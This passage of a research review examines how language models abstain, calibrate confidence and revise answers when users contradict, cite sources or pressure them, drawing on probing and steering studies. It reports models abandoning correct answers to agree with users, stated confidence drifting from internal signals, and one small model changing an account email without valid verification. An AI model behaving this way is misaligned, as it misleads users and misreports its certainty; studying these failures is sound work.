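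Wu and colleagues concluded that models have trouble combining the steps of answering, judging confidence and weighing the stakes. Putting each step in a separate prompt helped considerably. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the steps in a single prompt didn't help (−3.29). That fits the penalty experiment, where an instruction to use confidence also failed. But GPT-4o did respond to a threshold that Kumaran and colleagues stated in a single prompt, so separate prompts may be less important when the model is given the threshold.

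Stating the threshold doesn't make every model follow it, though. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the prompt stated the threshold, and an added line limited replies to an answer or "I abstain." At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the small models' average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The small models already abstained so often that the rate had little room to rise, but Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that abstained less, went only from 38% to 41%.

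Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this either. When the researcher told the small models how likely their proposed answer was to be right, their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Larger models may do better. In an earlier test cited in the paper, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored higher by abstaining every time.

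### Permission to abstain matters more than the penalty

Abstaining also meant different things in the experiments. In the penalty test, it meant giving up and scoring zero points. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, choosing option 5 meant asking a better-informed model for advice, which sounds like a sensible next step and carried no penalty.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested directly whether the payoff for abstaining matters more than the penalty for mistakes. If abstaining earns $g$ points, the threshold becomes

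$$p>\frac{L+g}{1+L}$$

Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini factual questions, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and deducting 1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. Whenever GPT-5 mini abstained, they asked for its best guess, and from these guesses they found that it had withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 raises the confidence threshold to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini then withheld about the same share of wrong answers, 47%.

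A larger reward for abstaining had much more effect. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer still earned only 1, the model withheld 78% of its wrong answers. It should have abstained every time, since even a correct answer earned 39 points less than abstaining, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers.

Asking a model to state its confidence also affected abstention. When Zong and colleagues dropped this request from their full prompt, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. Experiments on hostile demands should therefore ask for confidence in every condition. If only the polite prompts included the request, researchers could mistake its effect for an effect of tone.

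Explicit permission to reject the question also helps. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from mathematics problems and let models choose one of the remaining options or abstain. When the prompt stated only the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the problems it had solved every time with the correct option present. An instruction to abstain if no option was valid reduced this to 9%.

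The figure stayed between 9% and 10% whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. A model that identifies every option as wrong should abstain at any of these penalties, so this result is weaker evidence that models ignore penalties than it may seem. The remaining errors may be cases where the model didn't identify every option as wrong.

If these results carry over to hostile messages, telling a model "don't you dare say you don't know" should affect abstention more than threatening to penalize wrong answers. The experiments don't show how adding an insult would change either effect.

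### Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

A model may abstain more often because it has become less confident or because it requires more confidence before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these causes in Gemma using activation steering, which changes a model's hidden activations directly. They averaged the activations for 25 questions on which Gemma was confident and for 25 on which it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference while Gemma answered other questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

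Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% in the first condition and 54% in the second. The intervention shows that something in these activations controls abstention. But the researchers defined "confident" by how much more probable the best answer was than the abstention option, so the difference may partly reflect a readiness to answer.

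Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into decisions. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always picked the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

In all four models, stated confidence improved predictions of abstention even after the researchers accounted for internal confidence, which was based on the option probabilities. To measure stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer from the first round and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain." Stated confidence had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with internal confidence and was worse than internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

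Unlike most probes of confidence, one probe of Gemma's activations predicted the model's stated and internal confidence directly. Using the activations at the last token before the answer, it explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in internal confidence. Much of what it captured about stated confidence was missing from the option probabilities, so stated confidence isn't just a noisy copy of them. At the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, the activations predicted almost nothing about either measure.

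The activations poorly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. Gemma's decisions to abstain therefore seem to depend on confidence signals that are only loosely related to correctness.

For GPT-4o, a 10-point fall in internal confidence near the 77% cutoff raised the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. If an insult raised abstention by the same amount, it might have lowered the model's confidence by 10 points or raised the cutoff from 77% to 87%. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the insult in a prompt with no option to abstain and measure the model's confidence there.

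## Contradiction after the answer: loss of confidence and the effect of harsher wording

A contradiction gives a model a reason to doubt its answer if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Researchers need to measure whether the model's confidence falls by the right amount, and whether it falls further when the wording is harsh. The best measurement of the fall comes from an experiment with polite contradictions. Researchers who made contradictions more forceful did not go as far as insults or threats, and they mostly counted changed answers instead of measuring confidence.

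### How far confidence falls

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared how much confidence a model lost with how much it should have lost under Bayes' rule. The study mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google.

In the first turn, Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured Gemma's internal confidence from the probabilities of the two option letters, after dividing the logits by 3.3 to correct for overconfidence. They never asked Gemma to state a confidence score.

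The second prompt repeated the question and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx", which left Gemma with no record of its choice. The prompt then described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no visible answer. Gemma then made a final choice, and the researchers again recorded the probability of its first choice, even if it had switched. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and visibility of its first answer.

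The adviser was fictitious, so the correct answers can't serve as the standard here. Gemma was right about 76% of the time, and an adviser that contradicted it on every question would be right only 24% of the time, whatever the prompt claimed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared Gemma with an ideal observer who takes the stated accuracy at face value. If the first answer has probability $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, the new probability should be

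$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

Take a first answer with a probability of 0.80 and an opposing adviser who is 70% accurate. If the first answer is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If it is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. The new probability is therefore

$$\frac{0.80\times0.30}{0.80\times0.30+0.20\times0.70}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx0.63$$

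In the example, confidence should fall by 0.17, and the model should keep its answer. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the formula prescribes. In the example, that would be a fall of 0.43, to 0.37, which makes the other option the better choice. The ratio summarizes trials with many starting points and accuracies, so it won't hold exactly for each one. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only 1.10 times the prescribed amount.

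Under the formula, $p'$ drops below 0.5 exactly when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence, so the model should switch only then. Against an adviser who is 60% accurate, it should keep any answer in which it has more than 60% confidence, but Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 92%. The cutoff was 96% for an adviser with 70% accuracy, and 77% even for one with 50% accuracy, whose answer carries no information. One possible reason is that the prompt put forward only the adviser's letter as an answer, which is why some other experiments separate the challenge from the proposed answer.

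These results all measure the effect of contradiction rather than hostility. The disagreement came from another model instead of the user, and the prompt added, "You can change your original answer if you want."

### Two errors that can cancel out

In ordinary chats, the model's earlier answer stays in the context, and that changes the result. The table shows the model's average final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. A positive number means the model was too confident given the advice, which is different from being too confident given its accuracy.

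| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma 3 12B overconfident by 0.21 when it received no advice. When it received opposing advice and its answer was hidden, it was underconfident by 0.30. When it saw both the answer and the opposing advice, the two errors partly offset each other. In the example with a starting confidence of 0.80, the advice alone lowers confidence by 0.34, about 2.0 times the Bayesian fall. Seeing the answer raises confidence by 0.21, so the result is 0.67, which is close to the correct 0.63 only by coincidence.

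Opposing advice still left GPT-4o underconfident by 0.25 even when its answer was in view. It changed its answer 84% of the time, compared with 39% for each Gemma model. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 36% of the time, but its probabilities weren't available. With the answer hidden, GPT-4o was underconfident by 0.31, but its confidence was already 0.15 too low when it received no advice, so about half of that shortfall has nothing to do with disagreement.

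In this experiment, the same model was overconfident or easily swayed depending on what was in the prompt, so either label alone can be misleading. These models are old, and newer ones may balance the two tendencies differently.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Copying alone can't explain why Gemma kept its visible answers. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then showed it the wrong number as its own first answer. Gemma corrected this answer about 75% of the time.

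The label on the answer mattered more. Gemma changed the visible answer 33% of the time when the prompt attributed it to another language model of similar size, but only 13% of the time when the answer was its own. When the answer was hidden, the rate was 31%. The new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same preference with a different method. They placed an answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence in that answer. Across six open-weight models on a standard knowledge test, confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a set of phrases. For GPT-5.2,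 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively.

The researchers did this for all four options of every question, so three of the four "own" answers were wrong, and the model would never have chosen many of them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, depending on the measure, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. Moving an answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and on this test it lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26.

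Models can be more confident in their own answers than in a user's and still often give way when users disagree. The user in this test doesn't dispute anything. The prompt contains only one answer, so nothing triggers the overreaction to disagreement that Kumaran and colleagues measured. An experiment on insults should keep the model's earlier answer in the same place in every condition, because a hostile message that quotes the answer, such as "You said B, you idiot", could change confidence just by moving the answer into the user's message.

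### From "I disagree" to "simply unacceptable"

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of harsher contradictions. It covers seven models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Ministral 3, Mistral's family of small models. For each model, the researchers selected up to 150 questions that it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 to which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer on the first set and the correct answer on the second, using the same wording for both.

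Four people who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each message put on the recipient. "I disagree with that" scored 2.25, "That's definitely wrong" scored 4.50, and "That answer is simply unacceptable" scored 6.00. Each message then asked the model, with a "please", to change its answer to a particular one. The harshest wording is curt but contains no insult or threat, and the ratings measure pressure, not hostility. The stronger messages also express more certainty, which a model might reasonably treat as weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

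A count of changed answers can't show whether a model listens to good objections or just gives in. Basta and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to detect a signal from their readiness to report one. Let $H$ be the share of conversations in which the model adopts the user's answer when the user is right, and $F$ the share when the user is wrong. Then

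$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A high $d'$ means the model gives way much more readily to users who are right than to users who are wrong. The value of $c$ is negative if the model gives way readily in general and positive if it rarely does.

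Under plain disagreement, GPT-6 Luna adopted the user's answer in 46% of conversations when the user was right and in 4% when the user was wrong. These rates have $z$ values of −0.10 and −1.75, so $d'$ is about 1.65 and $c$ is about 0.93. The published values are slightly lower because they include a small correction for extreme rates. The table compares plain disagreement with messages that cite a textbook.

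| Model | Plain: user wrong / right | $d'$ | $c$ | Citation: user wrong / right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% / 39.5% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14.0% / 69.7% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% / 46.0% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14.0% / 66.7% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% / 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97.3% / 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% / 83.0% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78.0% / 86.4% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
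| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% / 89.6% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74.0% / 85.9% | 0.43 | −0.85 |

Llama 3.3 70B adopted the user's answer at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its $d'$ and $c$ can't be estimated reliably. When the user asked it to double-check, Llama gave up only 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure caused it to adopt the user's answer.

Basta and colleagues measured the effect of harshness in separate conversations that each contained a single challenge. For each model, they fitted one slope across plain disagreement, claims of expertise and citations. The slope is the change in the log-odds of conceding for each extra point on the pressure scale. It was reliably positive only for Ministral 3 14B, at 0.26, or about 30% higher odds per point. For the two GPT-6 models it was about −0.65, so each extra point roughly halved the odds that they would concede.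 The other four models showed no clear effect.

Slopes for plain disagreement alone are a closer test of tone, and they give even less support to the idea that harsher wording makes models concede more. Ministral 3 14B's slope was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, and most of its overall effect came from citations. DeepSeek and Llama also had slopes near zero, while Ministral 3 8B conceded somewhat less as the wording grew stronger. The GPT-6 models conceded too rarely in some conditions for a meaningful estimate. These comparisons are exploratory, with 127 to 793 conversations for most of the models, so small effects could go undetected.

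Citations affected the models much more than forceful wording did. They made five of the seven models more likely to concede, and they lowered $d'$ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek abandoned 97% of its correct answers when the user cited a textbook, compared with 55% when the user simply disagreed. The textbooks cited for correct answers were real, and those cited for wrong answers were invented. Recognizing the real ones should have helped a model tell good objections from bad, but these four models became worse at it when the user cited a textbook.

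Bare repetition also led the GPT-6 models to abandon more correct answers than plain disagreement did. When the user repeated "No, the answer is B" (or whichever option the test called for), GPT-6 Luna abandoned 25% of its correct answers and GPT-6 Luna Pro abandoned 21%. However, the user repeated this up to five times, while the plain disagreement lasted at most three turns.

These results don't show how the models' confidence changed. A model that kept its answer after the "simply unacceptable" challenge might still have become less confident in it. Basta and colleagues couldn't use stated confidence to sort the questions because, before any challenge, it mostly lay between 83 and 99 even when the models were wrong.

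### Despair, bad arguments and politeness

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the contradiction fixed and changed only the sentence before it. The user asked a question, then pushed a particular answer three times, beginning with "Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." In one condition, nothing preceded this pushback. In eight others, the user preceded it with a fallacious argument, and in four with an emotion, such as "I feel hopeless about this." The study tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, on 200 questions in all 13 conditions, with reasoning switched off.

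By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotions. Compared with plain repetition for the same model and question, fallacies lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points and emotions by 3.2. The choice of opening sentence explained almost nothing about which conversations ended in agreement. Removing it from a statistical model reduced McFadden's $R^2$, a measure of fit, by 0.009, compared with 0.139 for the choice of language model and 0.485 for the type of question.

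No opening sentence was angry, insulting or threatening. The closest was an accusation that, unless the model agreed, "you simply don't care about helping me at all." The average for fallacies includes this opening and seven others, such as appeals to popularity and false claims that the model had already agreed.

Emotion did matter in one narrow case, when users were making personal choices such as whether to take a bath or a walk. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preference 85% of the time after a joyful first push. When the user then turned from joyful to worried, the rate fell to 30%. It was 72% at the same point when the user had been hopeless throughout. A change of mood had a larger effect than a constant bad mood, but these choices have no correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about calibration.

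Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested the effect of softer wording. They exposed six older models to up to four rounds of persuasive misinformation, both in its original wording and in a softer tone rewritten by GPT-4o. The models resisted the softer versions more in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and the average resistance score rose by 7.6 points out of 100.

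Much of the apparent effect of politeness could come from having GPT-4o rewrite the text. The versions it produced with statistics added also raised resistance, by an average of 5.2 points. The result therefore doesn't show that blunt messages persuade better, and the original messages weren't hostile.

### Doubt and flat denial

The FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) made "Are you sure?" a standard way to challenge a model. In the experiment, the question often led models to change their answers and lowered their overall accuracy. The models tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

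*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. The two challenges followed the same first answer in separate conversations, and neither proposed an alternative answer.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
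| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Bluntness alone does not explain why models gave way, because GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers after the mild question and only 30 after "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly after "You are wrong!", abandoning 93 correct answers and fixing only 11 wrong ones. The experiment can't isolate the effect of tone, because one challenge asks a question and the other makes a claim. Adding "That's incorrect, I'm afraid" would have helped, because it makes the same claim as "You are wrong!" more gently.

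Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100 in a third conversation, not after the challenges, so their results don't show how either challenge changed confidence. They added the score to a model's total when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total by a wide margin, 13,795 points, which they interpret as good calibration.

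The scores don't support that interpretation. With 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, Gemini would have earned 13,800 points by stating 100 every time. Its actual total is five points lower, so it gives no evidence that Gemini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The other three models did better than they would have by always stating 100. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 8,543 instead of 6,600. Yet GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were far less stable than Gemini under at least one of the challenges, so informative confidence before a challenge evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible response to it.

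### Which answers give way

Part of the difference between answers comes from how certain the model was beforehand. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same ten-option questions 50 or 100 times each and computed the entropy of the answers. They then gave the models a four-option version, suggested a fifth option that was always wrong, and asked each model to choose between that option and its own answer. The basic prompt neutrally invited the model to consider another option.

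The table shows how often models switched to the suggested option, depending on whether their earlier answers had all been the same.

| Questions | GPT-5.4: same / varied | Average of seven models: same / varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% / 18.1% | 29.0% / 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% / 16.3% | 24.5% / 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% / 21.9% | 10.1% / 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% / 29.9% | 16.2% / 29.9% |

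Models usually switched more often when their answers had varied. Some figures are imprecise, such as GPT-5.4's 21.9% in economics, which rests on only about 30 questions. But the pattern fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma was more likely to drop answers in which it had low internal confidence.

Guo and colleagues go too far when they attribute switches after perfectly consistent answers to "pure sycophancy" because the model had shown no uncertainty. A model that gives a different answer 3% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of producing 50 identical answers. The suggestion also came with fewer options than were used to measure uncertainty. In addition, a neutral invitation to consider another option expresses no opinion for the model to agree with.

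The researchers also varied the wording of the suggestion. Some versions were neutral, some said "I believe the correct answer is", and some attributed the answer to a doctor or a panel of economists. Models generally switched more often when the source had more authority. In GPT-5.4, this increase appeared mainly on questions where its earlier answers had varied. As with the textbooks, claims about evidence or expertise had more effect than forceful wording.

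Models also adopt a user's wrong answer more often when it is harder to check. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of logic puzzles that differed only in the final question. In one version, a single clue was enough to rule out the user's wrong answer, while the other required combining 4 to 16 clues. The eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. On simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, they did so 1.3% of the time.

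Most of the concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers to that puzzle in the other 12 conditions, before any pressure. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. A model with no good answer of its own isn't necessarily wrong to follow a confident user. Such a model's confidence in its first answer should be low even before the user objects.

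Reasoning at length removed these concessions in the two models tested with it. In 1,196 conversations with maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted a wrong answer on a puzzle or a set of equations. The share of hard puzzles that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at the first attempt also rose from 24% to 98%. Claude's improvement is harder to measure because some of its replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit. On the puzzle conversations that it completed in both settings, its adoption of wrong answers fell by 7.8 percentage points.

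In these experiments, models were most likely to concede at the first challenge. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84% of the final concessions first appeared right after it. Basta and colleagues found that the chance of conceding was highest at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, even though the wording became stronger with each turn. This is partly a selection effect, since the answers that survive the first challenge tend to be firmer.

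Asking models for their confidence during the exchange can change the outcome, as it did in the tests of abstention. Huang and colleagues found that models gave in to persuasion sooner when they had to report their confidence in each round, although the researchers had expected this to make the models more resistant.

These results suggest that questions of medium difficulty would leave room for an insult to have an effect in either direction, provided the test records the model's initial confidence on each one. Models almost never abandon their answers on simple facts, so an insult would need a very strong effect to produce a visible change. When they can't solve a puzzle, they often abandon their answers even if the user is polite, which leaves less room for an insult to add to the effect.

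### Telling a model to change only on evidence

If contradictions move models too much, a system prompt could tell them to ignore mere insistence. Basta and colleagues tried this with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to recheck its answer when the user repeats an objection, claims expertise or appeals to emotion, but to change the answer only if a specific argument or fact holds up. If the user gives no reasons, the model should ask for them.

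The instruction made Llama 3.3 70B much harder to mislead. When a user claimed expertise, it gave up 11% of its correct answers, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. Under the same pressure, GPT-6 Luna gave up 0.7% of its correct answers, down from 6.7%, and accepted 32% of valid corrections, down from 61%. GPT-6 Luna's $d'$ did not reliably improve, and it fell under plain disagreement. Ministral 3 3B hardly responded to the instruction.

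Llama got better at telling good corrections from bad, but only its gain for citations also exceeded the gain from a simple warning against agreeing with the user. The test may somewhat underestimate the instruction's effect, because the scripted user never answered when a model asked for reasons, whereas a real user with a good argument could have given it.

The customer-support test in the same paper gave models a fact they could check. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and the policy allowed this only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations, and neither did DeepSeek, Ministral 3 14B or the GPT-6 models. Ministral 3 3B made the change without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority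 in 45 of those 58. The scenarios all followed one template with a very explicit rule, so they are easier than most real disputes.

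## How far stated confidence departs from internal signals under user pressure

Most experiments in which a user contradicts the model count changed answers or record only one kind of confidence. To learn whether user pressure widens the gap between stated and internal confidence, researchers have to record both in the same dialogue and compare the gap with its size when the user is calm.

### The gap without pressure

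Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared stated confidence with an internal signal in a small model trained to forecast news events. Each prompt contained a question and some news articles, and the model ended its reply with a forecast and a probability. The researchers trained a probe on the activations from the model's reasoning to predict whether the forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were correct 44% of the time.

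The probe and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each, so the gap between them was mostly a matter of scale, which a simple correction can often fix. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on abstention, fitting a correction to a separate set of graded answers reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. A probe is already trained on graded answers, so comparing it with uncorrected stated confidence is a little unfair.

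Rescaling can't improve a poor ranking. In two larger GLM models, Sarfati and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.77 and 0.78 for probes. The probes also had much lower ECEs (0.054 and 0.102, against 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence). But on competition mathematics, a model trained to state calibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than its probe after the researchers corrected its scores (0.125 against 0.143).

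The gap can look much larger when the internal signal is token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same answers, without any user pressure.

Stated confidence and a probe's output can move together even when there is a gap between them. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecasting prompts, or inserted a fabricated one, and recorded the change in both signals. The signals moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. The same agreement might not hold when a user adds an insult, because an insult, unlike a news article, provides no evidence.

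### A probe that detects errors but not wrong answers

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested models on arithmetic problems with two to four steps, secretly replacing the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe distinguished the corrupted conversations from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups. It also worked on kinds of error left out of its training, with an AUROC above 0.91 every time.

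Four models without extended reasoning wrote 258 replies each, and none of the replies contained a hedging phrase, even though the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems from a clean conversation. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly chose very high or very low values, and their high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their low-confidence ones.

The probe's score was no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53), although the title suggests that the models knew about the errors and failed to say so. The probe was trained to detect corrupted steps, not wrong answers, and one trained on final answers might have done better. In one test, the model recalculated the corrupted step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The probe then raised far fewer alarms, but accuracy did not improve.

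### Orthogonal directions and steering

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained separate probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence from the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The accuracy probe predicted the share of correct answers when a model answered the same question 50 times. The confidence probe predicted the number a model gave when asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem. Both probes worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

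A linear probe's weights define a direction, and its score depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction. The cosine measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two probes is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). For example, the probes would be orthogonal in a model with only two activations if the first determined the accuracy score and the second the confidence score. Raising the second activation from 1 to 5 would then raise the confidence score without changing the accuracy score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

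That is roughly what two unrelated directions would give. In a space with 3,600 dimensions, which is typical for models of this size, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013. Orthogonal directions can still give correlated scores. This would happen if questions with a high activation along the first direction also tended to have a high activation along the second.

Miao and Ungar also compared several directions for accuracy with several for stated confidence. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, and in most layers the strongest was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe still predicted stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. Information about accuracy and information about stated confidence therefore overlap a little but are mostly separate.

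The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar derived another pair of directions by comparing average activations for high and low confidence, and for high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26 (about 75 degrees) when the prompt asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 (129 degrees) when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, and the prompt asked for the confidence rating before the solution, so the request for a solution seems to be responsible.

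These results are correlations, so a probe might be predicting stated confidence from something that merely accompanies it, such as the topic of the question. Steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma, can test whether the direction affects stated confidence. Miao and Ungar multiplied the direction by a strength $\alpha$ and added it to the activations. If it has an effect, stated confidence should rise and fall with $\alpha$. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at $\alpha=-0.75$ and 86% at $\alpha=0.75$. A direction derived from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on general knowledge questions, though much less in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other two models.

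It is less clear what the direction represents. To get a wide range of confidence scores, Miao and Ungar added different notes to the prompt. In the most negative note, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to keep its scores below 20 on most problems. The direction could therefore reflect the model following instructions about what score to give as much as its estimate of difficulty.

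Miao and Ungar then chose a steering strength for each question so that stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. But in *Wired for Overconfidence*, stronger steering improved calibration only up to a moderate strength in most settings, after which calibration leveled off or got worse.

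Token probabilities were the worst-calibrated measure in this experiment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.68 in every model. Stated confidence was more trustworthy than token probabilities but less trustworthy than the probe, so a researcher's conclusion about it would depend on which of the two served as the internal reference.

### Four signals in the same dialogues

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) recorded stated confidence and three internal signals before and after a user's follow-up message. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 trivia questions. Tran separated the user's action (asking again, agreeing or contradicting) from any answer the user supplied. The messages contain no insults or threats, and some include "please", so the experiment tests contradiction rather than hostility.

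The model got 119 of the 200 questions right at first. The table shows how each second message changed that.

| Second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Contradiction only | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Contradiction and right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
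| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Contradiction and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The model rarely corrected a mistake unless the user supplied the right answer. Across the other models and question sets that Tran kept in the analysis, contradicting the model and giving the right answer led it to correct at least four times as many mistakes as asking again or agreeing did. Everyday rewordings of the messages gave similar results.

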